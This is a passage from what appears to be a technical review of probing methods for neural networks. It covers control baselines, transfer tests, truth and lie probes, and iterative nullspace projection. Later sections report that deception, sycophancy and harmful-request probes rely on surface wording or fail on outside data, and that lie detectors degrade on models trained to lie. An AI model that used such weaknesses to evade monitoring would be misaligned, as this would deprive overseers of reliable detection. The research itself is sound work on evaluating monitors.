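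*Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams* (2026) uses probes to look for dependencies between tool calls, the requests that a model sends to outside programs such as an order database. On a copy of the language model Qwen3-32B with random weights, a probe reached an AUC of 0.755. In a test with a Hewitt–Liang control, probes on the random network scored 0.159 higher with real labels than with random ones, so a probe can pass this check for memorising even when the network has learned nothing. The signal probably came from the positions of the calls. In customer-service runs, models tend to find the user, then fetch the order, then change or cancel it, and five numbers describing the positions of the calls gave an AUC of 0.792 without any network.

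Probes can decode some properties only after the network has been trained. *Inside the Loop* (2026) studies small transformers that follow a chain of links between nodes. On an untrained network, probes for the intermediate nodes scored within 0.008 of chance. Random layers can spread information about a word's identity or position, but they are unlikely to carry out several look-ups in the right order.

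*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes making this comparison a formal hypothesis test. The title comes from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and, using standard statistics, found brain activity that predicted the emotions in the pictures. In the paper, a probe similarly predicts the sentiment of film reviews, with some success, from the activations of a BERT with random weights.

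A simple version of such a test takes R random copies of the network, fits a probe to each, and counts the number k that score at least as well as the trained network. Then

p = (k + 1) / (R + 1).

If none of 19 random copies matches the trained network, p is 1/20, or 0.05. Making random copies takes little compute because nobody has to train them. A small p means only that training made some difference, so the researcher should also report the size of the gap. The paper also suggests resetting a single block of the network, which can help locate where the difference arises.

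### When a property appears

Researchers can find out when an encoding appeared by probing checkpoints saved during training. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) probes the vectors that Pythia-160M, a small language model, uses to score possible next words. At step 0, before training, probes for 35 word categories typically did about as well as probes for random labels. All the categories became decodable between steps 128 and 1,000, 19 of them at step 256.

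The point in training at which a skill seems to appear depends heavily on the probe's labels. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) follows moral language through 37 early checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, a model whose developers publish its training history. A standard probe passed 70% accuracy by step 1,000, mostly because morally loaded words had become easy to separate from other words. A stricter test required the probe to classify sentences by how their words combine, in constructions missing from its training data. Accuracy on that test started at about 55%, climbed between steps 2,000 and 9,000, and levelled off near 82%. A researcher with only the first probe would have dated the model's encoding of moral meaning several thousand steps too early.

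Conneau and colleagues found that as their translation systems trained, sentence length became harder to decode even though the translations improved. Most other probing scores levelled off early. If a probe's score stops rising long before the model's performance does, the probed property probably doesn't explain the later improvement.

### Training a model that has no use for the property

Even a clear rise in probe accuracy during training doesn't show that the model encoded a property because its task required it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* with control datasets, in which a property such as tense never varies. They used MultiNLI, a natural language inference dataset with 392,702 training pairs.

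1. Use a parser to find the main verb of every sentence, and keep only the pairs in which both sentences are in the past tense. This left 69,652 pairs.
2. Draw an ordinary sample of the same size from the full collection.
3. Train one copy of an encoder on each set.
4. Freeze both encoders and train the same kind of probe on each, using Conneau and colleagues' sentences, half of which are in the present tense.

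A model trained on the control dataset gains nothing from tracking the tense of the main verb, because the tense is the same whatever the answer. Ravichander and colleagues built similar datasets in which every subject or every object was singular. The table gives probe accuracy for an encoder that averages its hidden states, where guessing would score 50%.

| Property | Word vectors at the start | Ordinary data | Control dataset |
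|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | ready-made | 82.93 | 82.79 |
| Subject number | ready-made | 79.53 | 78.81 |
| Object number | ready-made | 76.11 | 75.48 |
| Tense | random | 63.75 | 63.07 |
| Subject number | random | 68.50 | 69.12 |
| Object number | random | 63.89 | 63.77 |

The probe decoded tense almost exactly as well from the model that didn't need it for its task as from the model that did. The data was split by verb form, so the probe could not have done this by memorising verbs.

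Much of the information about tense came from the ready-made word vectors. When Ravichander and colleagues trained the encoder on all of MultiNLI, the tense probe scored 82.5% with ready-made vectors and 61.4% with vectors that started out random. The ready-made vectors account for about two-thirds of the margin over guessing. The researchers point out that probing a model with ready-made vectors tests two rounds of training at once, first on the word vectors and then on inference.

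The probe may have supplied some of the remaining 11 points, because the other verbs in a sentence often indicate its tense. Even if an encoder only keeps words distinguishable, a probe could learn some of these clues from the probe's training sentences.

The control datasets are imperfect. The parser's method agreed with Conneau and colleagues' tense labels only 89% of the time, so the datasets probably include some present-tense sentences. Other verbs in a sentence could also be in a different tense, which might have made tense useful to the encoder. With ready-made vectors, the control models scored lower in 10 of 12 comparisons across four encoders and three properties, by up to 2.6 points. A property's usefulness for the task may therefore add a little to the score. But the 82.93% alone gives no grounds for concluding that the inference task teaches a model about tense or requires it.

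A researcher could apply the method to law by training one model only on offences that require intent, and another on the same number of cases, including offences that require only recklessness or negligence. If a probe could decode intent equally well from both models, the need to tell these offences apart could hardly have produced the encoding.

### A letter inserted as noise

Real sentences always leave some doubt about what a task requires, so Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial task. The model received pairs of strings made of the letters a and b and had to predict whether both strings began with the same letter. The researchers then inserted the letter c into a random half of the strings, at a random place after the first letter, where it could not affect the answer.

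A recurrent encoder with 200 units learned to judge without error whether two strings began with the same letter. The task did not require knowing whether a string contained a c, but a probe could tell this from the encoder's vectors with 90.3% accuracy, against 50.2% for guessing. Ravichander and colleagues call this incidental encoding. When c appeared in every pair that began with the same letter and in no others, it gave away the answer, and the probe scored 100%. Because the probe already scored 90.3% when the letter was useless, its score could rise by less than 10 points when the letter became useful.

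They tried to remove information about the letter c by training the encoder to defeat an adversary, a second classifier trained at the same time to detect the letter. The adversary's accuracy dropped to about chance, but a fresh probe trained afterwards on the same encoder still found the letter at least 94% of the time. The encoder had learned to defeat that classifier without discarding the information.

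The size of the encoder mattered more. The researchers varied it from 10 to 600 units, and the c was harder to decode from the smaller encoders, though accuracy on the task stayed about the same throughout. When a network has spare capacity, training puts little pressure on it to discard information it doesn't need. Modern language models have vectors of several thousand numbers, so incidental encoding is probably common in them.

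Ravichander and colleagues did not probe an untrained encoder on these strings. Random layers might have passed the c along just as well, in which case training only failed to remove the letter and didn't encode it. A control dataset and an untrained network test different things, and a strong claim about learning needs both.

### What fine-tuning changes

Most current models learn first from a huge amount of general text, then from a specific task. The second stage, called fine-tuning, is usually much shorter. In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT on inference, answering questions about a passage, and parsing grammar. They compared probes on each fine-tuned version with probes on the base model. The table gives the base model's F1 score and each fine-tuned version's difference from it, in points.

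| Probed property | Base | Word vectors only | Random weights | Inference | Questions | Parsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 97.5 | −9.0 | −13.6 | −0.2 | −1.5 | −0.2 |
| Phrase types | 84.4 | −24.1 | −12.9 | −2.2 | +0.1 | +4.4 |
| Who did what to whom | 92.9 | −13.6 | −15.0 | −0.4 | −2.9 | −0.5 |
| Relations between things | 79.5 | −20.7 | −40.5 | −0.8 | −0.4 | −2.5 |

Randomising the weights lowers scores on these tasks by 13 to 41 points, while fine-tuning mostly lowers them by less than three. Repeating the fine-tuning from the same starting point changed the scores by about 0.7 points, so several of the differences could be due to chance. The clearest gain was in identifying phrase types after training on parsing, which is also a grammar task.

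Fine-tuning mostly changed the top layers. For natural language inference, Merchant and colleagues could freeze all but the last few layers during fine-tuning with little loss of accuracy. Fine-tuning on parsing changed more of the model, starting at about layer 4 or 5 of 12. The representations also changed more for text like the fine-tuning data than for sentences from Wikipedia. A researcher who probes a charge-prediction model with everyday sentences may therefore find representations much like the base model's.

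Later work is consistent with this. *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (Zhou and Srikumar, 2021) found that fine-tuning moves examples with different task labels further apart while largely keeping their original arrangement. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) finds that fine-tuning small language models increases the task information in each layer. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) surveys earlier work and reports that probes trained on a base model often work on its instruction-tuned version too, with exceptions. In the 2022 charge-prediction study, probes for criminal elements did about as well on base models as on models trained to predict charges.

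Fine-tuning adds little that a probe can detect, yet it improves performance a lot, perhaps because it teaches the model to use information it already had. Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026), in *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, studied a model that answers questions about diagrams. Linear probes could decode an arrow's direction from the model's hidden states, but the model named the direction correctly only 53.9% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The researchers fine-tuned the language part on 4,900 examples and left the image-processing part frozen. Accuracy rose to 70.8%, while the probes' results stayed largely the same.

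Yoshida and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning made existing signals usable. They caution that they used a light form of fine-tuning, which adjusts relatively few numbers, and that it may have changed the model in non-linear ways that their linear probes could not detect.

Training can also change a model's behavior without removing the encoding behind it. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) examines models that developers had trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning on harmless data made some of them refuse less often, but a probe fitted before the fine-tuning could still separate harmful from harmless requests using activations from the request's tokens. At the last token before the reply, the signal had weakened along with the refusals. A researcher who probed only that token would have wrongly concluded that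 the model was losing the distinction.

### Encoding a fact and reporting it

A study from November 2026 measured both encoding and behaviour throughout a model's training. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, worked with OLMo 3 32B, an open model with published checkpoints. Research on introspection asks whether a model can report on its own internal states. To create a state with a known correct answer, they gave the model nine numbered sentences and altered its activations on one of them:

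h ← h + α r v.

h is the vector of a token in the chosen sentence, v is a unit vector, and r is the typical length of a vector at that layer. With α = 4, the added vector is four times as long as a typical one. The direction of v was either random or stood for a concept such as "volcanoes", and the words of the sentence stayed the same.

The prompt then asked which sentence had been altered, and the researchers took the digit from 1 to 9 that the model scored highest as its answer. They also trained a linear probe to identify the altered sentence from the vector at the last token of the prompt, where the model gives its answer. The probe used layer 24 of 64 throughout. Random guessing would be correct 11.1% of the time.

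| Training stage | Layer altered | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 0 | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 0 | 99.1% | 89.6% |
| Released base model | 6 | 83.1% | 37.7% |

Before the network was trained, the probe already scored 37.2%, compared with 11.3% when its labels were shuffled. Random attention weights are enough to carry a trace of the disturbance forward. In a test of three other networks with random weights, the disturbance was twice as strong and the prompt contained no question. Probes could still detect the trace 256 tokens after the sentences ended, with 21.5% accuracy compared with 10.9% when nothing had been altered.

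Most of the encoding nevertheless came from training, since the probe's accuracy rose from 37.2% to 98.3% within the first 8.4 billion tokens. At that point the model's answers were no better than guesses, even though a linear probe could read the information almost perfectly from the vector at the position where the model had to answer.

Part of that gap may exist because a model so early in training does not understand the question, or because the probe had learned from 288 labelled trials while the model received no examples. Neither reason fully explains the last row of the table. The finished model can do the task, since it was right 89.6% of the time when the change was at layer 0, but with the change at layer 6 it named the right sentence less than half as often as the probe did.

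The 89.6% figure is favourable because Rubin and colleagues tried several layers and strengths, then chose as the main setting the one where the released model answered best. They warn that the disturbance leaves such an obvious trace, even in a random network, that the model may be able to report it without any general ability to inspect its internal computation. A correct answer also does not establish that the model relied on the features the probe found.

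## Checking whether the probe reads the skill or a surface correlate

A probe can pass the checks for memorisation and for the effect of training and still detect a surface correlate instead of the skill. For example, a probe meant to detect intent might rely on the words "deliberately" and "intentionally". A language model probably learns that these words are similar, so the probe could score higher on the real task than on its control task, and higher on the trained network than on an untrained one, without detecting intent.

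Like wording, sentence length and punctuation can mislead a probe. Sentences about intent may contain more quotation marks than others, or they may be longer because judges explain how they inferred a state of mind. Test sentences from the same source share these patterns, so a probe that relies on them can still score well.

### Surface baselines

A surface baseline uses the same training and test texts as the probe but none of the model's activations. The simplest version counts how often each word occurs in a text and ignores word order. Counting n-grams, which are sequences of n neighbouring words, preserves a little of it.

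TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) gives less weight to words that occur everywhere. For a word w in a text d,

TF-IDF(w, d) = count of w in d × log(N / n_w),

where N is the number of texts and n_w is the number that contain w. A word that occurs in every text gets a weight of log 1, or zero. The researcher then trains a logistic regression on the weighted counts.

Naive Bayes compares how common each word is in the two classes and multiplies the ratios:

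odds of intent = P(intent) / P(no intent) × Π [P(word | intent) / P(word | no intent)],

where Π means the product over all the words in the text. Suppose the classes are equally large, "deliberately" is 20 times as common in intent sentences, "accident" is a quarter as common, and all other words are equally common in both. A sentence with both words then has odds of 20 × 1/4, or 5 to 1, in favour of intent. The method is naive because it treats the words as independent of each other.

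The researcher should also try classifiers that use only a text's length, its punctuation or its place in the document. The probe needs to beat the best of these baselines. Legal researchers have used a word baseline this way when probing for factors, the recurring facts that favour one side in a type of case.

If a classifier trained on word counts scores 93% and the probe scores 95%, the probe may still be detecting intent, but the dataset can't show that it is. A low word-count score doesn't rule out reliance on cue words, because word counts treat synonyms as unrelated while a language model's vectors place them close together. A probe could therefore respond to many related cue words, including some missing from its training data.

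### Contrast pairs

A contrast pair changes the property being probed but keeps the wording. If the property is intent to injure, a good pair would be "He deliberately broke the window and accidentally hurt the guard" and "He accidentally broke the window and deliberately hurt the guard". The two sentences contain the same words, so a classifier based on word counts must give them the same score.

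The researcher writes a few hundred pairs in which only one sentence has the property, keeps each pair on one side of the train-test split, and counts how often the probe scores the sentence with the property higher. Guessing would be right for half the pairs. It also helps to write pairs that state the same fact in different words, such as "He meant to hurt the guard" and "Hurting the guard was his aim". A probe that detects intent should separate the sentences in the first kind of pair and score both sentences in the second kind similarly.

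### Data from another source

In a transfer test, the researcher trains the probe on one source and applies it unchanged to another with different authors, topics or formats. For example, they might train an intent probe on one court's judgments and test it on witness statements. With several sources, the researcher can leave out each in turn and train on the rest. *Latent Undertow* (2026) does this with 29 datasets. Its best type of probe had an average AUC of 0.918 on the omitted datasets, compared with 0.998 on new examples from datasets used in training.

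That average covers only the seven datasets that contain both classes, because AUC requires both. Accuracy can be calculated with only one class, but it depends on the cut-off. On one omitted dataset, all five types of probe had an accuracy below 3%, and the paper attributes such failures to a shift in the scale of the scores. A probe may still rank examples well after such a shift, so AUC is worth reporting wherever possible.

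The surface baseline, a word classifier, should be given the same transfer test as the probe. It is trained on the probe's source data, then tested unchanged on the probe's target data. Garg calls the resulting score the transfer floor.

### Probes for harmful requests

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, September 2025) uses all three checks on probes that detect harmful requests to language models. Wang and colleagues trained a support vector machine, a linear-style classifier, on the vector of each prompt's last token. The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, and the harmful ones from BeaverTailsEval. The table shows percentage accuracy on new prompts from these sources and on three outside datasets.

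| Model | Same sources | Dolly (all harmless) | HarmBench (all harmful) | AdvBench (all harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | 99.6 | 84.6 | 29.5 | 34.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5 | 86.0 | 29.0 | 41.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.6 | 84.0 | 30.5 | 43.4 |

AdvBench contains only harmful prompts, so the 34.2% for Gemma is the share that the probe flagged as harmful. The probe also flagged 15.4% of Dolly's harmless prompts. It could therefore still tell the two apart to some extent, but its average accuracy on the two datasets was only 59.4%, where guessing gives 50%. Probes on larger models did no better. When trained with harmful prompts from another dataset, the probe on Gemma-3-27b flagged none of the HarmBench prompts. Part of the drop in accuracy may come from a badly placed cut-off, which the accuracy figures can't rule out.

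Naive Bayes classifiers trained on the same splits, with single words and word pairs as features, scored between 84% and 100% on prompts from familiar sources, with most above 95%. Wording alone is therefore nearly enough to classify the prompts in these datasets, so a probe's score of 99% on them is poor evidence that it detects harm.

Wang and colleagues then used GPT-4o to make harmless, or "cleaned", versions of the harmful prompts, changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread". For this test they trained the probes on prompts from the benchmark itself and from Alpaca. The correct answer for a cleaned prompt is "harmless", so an accuracy of 24.4% means the probe flagged 75.6% of them as harmful. They also had GPT-4o rephrase the cleaned prompts to remove the typical phrasing of a harmful request. The table shows the results for AdvBench, in per cent.

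| Model | Original | Cleaned | Cleaned and rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | 99.0 | 24.4 | 82.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5 | 20.6 | 96.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5 | 26.4 | 99.8 |

The cleaned prompts are good evidence that the probes rely on phrasing, although a probe might flag some of them just for being odd. The rephrased prompts are weaker evidence. In the transfer test, probes trained on other datasets classified most of the unfamiliar harmful prompts as harmless. The probes in this test might likewise classify any rephrased prompt as harmless, even a harmful one. Running them on the original harmful prompts, rephrased in the same way, would test this.

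Individual words can also trigger false alarms. The probes wrongly flagged 40–80% of the questions in XSTest, a collection of safe questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to "kill a Python process". Using other layers or types of classifier did not solve the problem.

### Truth probes and the word "not"

Researchers probing for truth went through more rounds of claims and corrections. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) built a dataset of 6,084 true and false statements on six topics. For most topics, they took a fact from a table ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1") and made a false version by swapping in a value from another row ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34"). They trained a small non-linear network on the language model's activations for statements on five topics and tested it on the sixth.

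The classifier's average accuracy at the best of five layers was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for LLaMA2-7b. The same classifier reached only 54% on BERT's sentence vectors, so the statements' general content helped little. Azaria and Mitchell concluded that the models have an internal representation of whether a statement is accurate.

The statements covered six topics, but nearly all were affirmative. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) repeated the experiment on LLaMA 30b and added negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives percentage accuracy on scientific facts.

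| Layer | Affirmative | Negated | Negated, with some negated training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 82.6 | 40.8 | 52.6 |
| Fourth from last | 82.1 | 37.3 | 56.8 |
| Eighth from last | 81.0 | 37.3 | 60.1 |

A probe that completely ignored "not" would get a negated statement wrong whenever it got the original right, so it would score about 17% at the last layer. The actual scores are between that and chance. For the last column, the training data also included the affirmative versions of the test facts and 550 negated statements about companies. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training data, and expected larger sets of negated examples to help.

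*The Geometry of Truth*, by Marks and Tegmark, suggests that a probe trained to detect truth might instead detect how closely the things in a statement are associated. In affirmative statements about cities, truth goes with close association, as between Paris and France. In negated statements the relationship reverses, since "Paris is not in France" is false. Marks and Tegmark therefore trained probes on statements together with their opposites, which improved accuracy on other datasets. On the two larger LLaMA-2 models, probes trained only on comparisons such as "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" were more than 95% accurate on Spanish–English translations.

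Marks and Tegmark also tested whether their truth probes were only detecting plausible text. The probability LLaMA-2-70B assigned to a translation statement correlated with the statement's truth at 0.95 for affirmative statements and −0.89 for negated ones. They trained other probes to distinguish likely from unlikely text, using 10,000 non-factual texts that ended in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. These probes did well on affirmative translations but worse than chance on some datasets where true statements are improbable, so plausibility can't account for the truth probes' success across datasets.

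When a transfer floor is below chance, a probe has to beat chance as well as the floor. For one of Garg's floors, a word classifier trained on "larger than" statements got every "smaller than" statement wrong, presumably because it had learned that statements starting with a large number are true. The published probes for the same transfer scored 7% on the 13-billion-parameter model and 55% on the 70-billion one. The larger model's probe is far above the floor but barely better than chance.

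### Two directions for truth

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure on negated statements with two directions. They approximate the representation of a statement as

a = μ + τt_G + τpt_P,

where μ is the average vector for the topic, τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The direction t_G points from false to true in both kinds of statement, while t_P reverses when the statement is negated.

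| Statement | τ | p | τp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The last column is 1 exactly when the city and country belong together, so in these examples t_P is the direction of close association.

A difference-of-means probe trained on affirmative statements finds θ = 2(t_G + t_P). On negated statements, the true and false averages differ by 2(t_G − t_P), so the gap between their scores is

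2(t_G + t_P) · 2(t_G − t_P) = 4(‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²).

If t_G and t_P have the same length, the gap is zero and the probe is no better than guessing. If t_P is longer, the probe ranks false negated statements above true ones, which would explain scores below 50%. With equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements in training, the t_P terms cancel and the probe's direction is 2t_G. Levinstein and Herrmann added 550 negated statements to about 16,000 affirmative ones, which may be why the negated statements helped so little.

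On LLaMA3-8B, Bürger and colleagues tested a classifier that is based on t_G and corrects for whether the statement is affirmative or negated. The table compares its results, in per cent, with those of logistic regression trained on the same balanced data.

| Test | Classifier based on t_G | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| New topics | 93.9 | 94.5 |
| Statements joined by "and" or "or" | 75.1 | 70.2 |
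| The model's own lies and honest replies in role-play | 95 | 79 |

On new topics, logistic regression did just as well, so performance there seems to come mostly from balanced training data. The advantage in role-play is large, but it is based on 104 replies from one model, which one of the researchers sorted by hand after excluding ambiguous replies.

Keller and Eisenmann take the result to mean that a model determines whether a statement is true in its early to middle layers. The data don't support that strong a conclusion, because the training statements were mostly simple and uncontroversial, and Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that such statements can't be used to separate "true" from "commonly believed". It would be better to test the probe on widely believed falsehoods.

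A language model could plausibly learn to encode truth because doing so helps it predict text. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) studies a one-layer transformer trained on data in which true statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false with false. In such data, whether the earlier statements are true helps predict what comes next. The network first memorised individual facts and later learned to separate true from false statements linearly.

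### Judging probes by transfer

An October 2026 study, *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, draws its main conclusions from outside datasets. It chooses each probe's layer using the training data, so the outside scores remain a fair test. The table gives the best AUC of five probes on Llama-3.1-8B.

| Behaviour | Familiar data | Outside data |
|---|---|---|
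| Deception | 1.000 | 0.992 (AI Liar), 0.706 (Roleplaying) |
| High-stakes situations | 0.996 | 0.774 (real conversations) |
| Sycophancy | 0.976 | 0.879 (arithmetic) |

The deception probes learned from contrast pairs, which contained the same unfinished fact once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive. The probe read only the tokens of the fact. Word counts on those tokens couldn't distinguish the two versions, because the wording was identical. But attention carries information forward from the instruction, so the probe could still have learned to detect the word "deceptive" several tokens earlier.

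That explanation fits the AI Liar result less well, because the prompts there describe a situation instead of naming the behaviour. But AI Liar still resembles the training data in that the replies in each pair are identical. In Roleplaying the replies differ, and the AUC drops to 0.706. Model size may also matter, since an earlier probe on a 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.964 on Roleplaying.

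A probe could score well on sycophancy by detecting only whether a reply agrees with the user. Every sycophantic reply does, and so do 29% of the honest replies in the training data, because the user was right. A classifier that detects only agreement would therefore score the sycophantic reply above the honest one in 71% of comparisons and tie in the rest, for an AUC of 0.71 + 0.29/2, or 0.855. If the arithmetic data have the same mix, the best probe's AUC of 0.879 is only slightly better. The researchers acknowledge that they did not check for this shortcut.

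### Narrow training data or a missing skill

If a probe fails to transfer to new data, it doesn't detect the property reliably. The model may still have the skill, because the probe's training data may have been too narrow to separate the skill from its correlates.

The harmful-request study supports this reply. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether prompts were safe, the models were right 96.5–100% of the time, including on AdvBench and HarmBench, so they could draw the distinction that the probes had missed. But a direct question may prompt a computation that the model doesn't carry out when it only reads a request, so these answers don't establish that the probed vectors contained the distinction.

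*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) comes closer to settling this question for probes for truth. A probe trained only on contexts where the correct answer is also the answer the model is supposed to give can't learn which of the two to follow, so it may fail where they differ. A new probe trained on mixed contexts recovered the truth perfectly from the same activations at the same position, which shows that the information was present even where the earlier probe failed.

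Training probes on more varied data often helps them transfer to new datasets. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) reviews several studies in which truth probes trained on one dataset transferred poorly, and one in which joint training on diverse datasets improved transfer. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) concludes that a single boundary may separate true from false across tasks. Detectors can still fail when a model has the relevant knowledge. *Did You Lie?* reports that activation-based lie detectors improve with more capable models when a prompt tells the model to lie, but get much worse when the model has been trained to lie. The models' written reasoning gave evidence that they still held beliefs that contradicted their lies.

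To tell whether the probe reads the skill or a surface correlate, the researcher should train a new probe, without changing the model, on examples from several varied sources, including contrast pairs. The researcher should then test the probe on a source not used in training and on new contrast pairs for which the surface baseline scores at chance.

| Result for the new probe | Most likely explanation |
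|---|---|
| It succeeds on the new source and the new pairs | the first probe's training data were too narrow |
| It succeeds only on sources that it trained on | the probe relies on cues specific to each source |
| It fails, but the model draws the distinction when asked | the model works it out only when asked, or encodes it elsewhere or non-linearly |
| It fails, and so does the model when asked | the model probably lacks the skill |

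The second result is possible even for truth. When Bürger and colleagues removed both t_G and t_P from the activations, a probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but the direction it found did not work on other topics. Training a probe only on the target data therefore can't show whether it reads the skill or a surface correlate, because it may find a cue that works only on that topic.

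*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) offers another test for when labelled target data are available. The test breaks the source activations into principal components, the directions along which they vary most. From the top 100, it adds one component at a time, choosing whichever most improves the AUC on part of the target data. The probe's weights are still trained only on source data, and the probe is scored on held-out target examples. Because the method uses target labels to choose components, the score is an upper bound on transfer, not a fair estimate of it. A high score means that the source data already contained a direction that transfers, but ordinary training did not pick it out.

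## Checking whether the model uses what the probe finds

A model can encode intent and still predict charges without using it. The probe and the model's next layer receive the same vector, but they may use different parts of it. Suppose the vector is (a, b), where a encodes intent and b encodes the value of the stolen goods, and the next layer computes 3b. A probe can predict intent perfectly from a, and it would score the same if the next layer computed 3a + 3b. To tell these two models apart, the researcher has to intervene by changing a, leaving b alone, and running the remaining layers to see whether the predicted charge changes.

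### Correcting the activations in mid-sentence

In *Under the Hood* (2018), Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues studied how a recurrent language model chooses between singular and plural verbs, which is hard when other nouns stand between the subject and the verb. They trained probes to predict the verb's number from the model's activations, then used the probes to alter those activations.

1. Run the model on the sentence up to the subject, and pause it there.
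2. Have the probe predict the verb's number, and compute its error E against the correct number.
3. Move the activations a small step in the direction that reduces the error: a ← a − η ∂E/∂a, with η = 0.5.
4. Run the model on the rest of the sentence as usual.

For a logistic probe trained with cross-entropy, ∂E/∂a equals (p − y)w, where p is the predicted probability, y is the correct label and w is the probe's weight vector. The step is therefore parallel to w, and it is largest when the probe assigns a high probability to the wrong label.

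After "An official estimate issued in 2003", the unaltered model gave "suggest" a slightly higher probability than "suggests". With the correction, "suggests" was clearly more probable, and the predictions for the words between the subject and the verb hardly changed. Across the whole test, the share of correct verbs rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on ordinary sentences, and from 70.7% to 75.6% on nonsense sentences with the same grammar. The first gain is only three of 41 sentences, so the gain of 18 among the 369 nonsense sentences is better evidence.

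The correction used the right answer, so it isn't a way to improve a language model. But the verb came at least four words after the subject, so the model's later steps must have responded to the direction the probe found. Nanda and colleagues changed Othello-GPT's predicted moves, which is the same kind of evidence.

A model may respond to a direction it does not normally rely on. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) cites a 2024 finding by Makelov and colleagues that an intervention can shift the output through an otherwise dormant pathway. To test whether the model needs a property, researchers remove that property instead.

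### Removing one direction

Let w be the probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1. The part of h that lies along w is (w · h)w, and subtracting it gives

h′ = h − (w · h)w.

The probe can no longer tell any two inputs apart, because

w · h′ = w · h − (w · h)(w · w) = 0.

For example, if w = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (5, 5), then w · h = 7 and h′ = (0.8, −0.6). The probe's score for h′ is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0.

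At this point, many researchers run the rest of the model from h′ and take a large loss of accuracy as evidence that the model needs the property, and a small loss as evidence that it doesn't. Both conclusions assume that h′ no longer contains the property, but we know only that this one probe can't detect it there.

In Jiang's example, a network stores a property y twice, so that h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first number. Removing the probe's direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can still read y perfectly from the second number. If the network's next layer uses the first number, the network fails even though the information is still there. If it uses the second, the output doesn't change, even though the network depends completely on y.

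To check for this, Jiang trained small networks on tasks such as tracking whether a string of bits has so far contained an odd number of ones. After removing the probe's direction, he fitted a new probe at the same layer. In one case the probe accuracy went from 0.987 to 0.988, and in 58 of 60 runs it stayed within 0.02 of the original. Removing the direction reduced one network's accuracy at counting brackets by almost a third, but barely affected other networks' accuracy on the odd-ones task. Neither result shows whether the network needed the information, because a new probe could still decode it.

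### Iterative nullspace projection

The obvious remedy is to keep going. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, train a probe, remove its direction, train another probe on what remains, and repeat until no linear probe does better than guessing the most common label. For a yes-or-no property, m rounds with unit directions w₁ to w_m give

P = (I − w_m w_mᵀ) … (I − w₂w₂ᵀ)(I − w₁w₁ᵀ),

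where I leaves a vector unchanged and wwᵀ picks out the part along w. Each new probe sees only vectors without the earlier directions, so its own direction is at right angles to them. The product then simplifies to

Ph = h − (w₁ · h)w₁ − (w₂ · h)w₂ − … − (w_m · h)w_m.

In Jiang's example, the first round removes (1, 0), the second removes (0, 1), and nothing of y is left. The method is named after the nullspace of a probe, the set of vectors for which its weights give a score of zero. For a property with k labels, the probe has k weight vectors, and each round removes all of them.

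Ravfogel and colleagues tested the method on word vectors for words with a male or female association. A linear classifier separated the two groups perfectly before the procedure and scored 49.3%, or chance level, after 35 rounds. A small non-linear network still scored 85.0%. A claim of erasure should therefore state which kind of probe can no longer decode the property.

### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues used this procedure to test which grammatical properties BERT needs to predict words. They erased one property at a time from BERT's last layer and measured how often the model still gave the right word. In the main experiment the word was visible in the input, so BERT was right 94% of the time before they erased anything. The table gives percentages, except for the number of directions.

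| Property | Probe accuracy | Guessing the most common label | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
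| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

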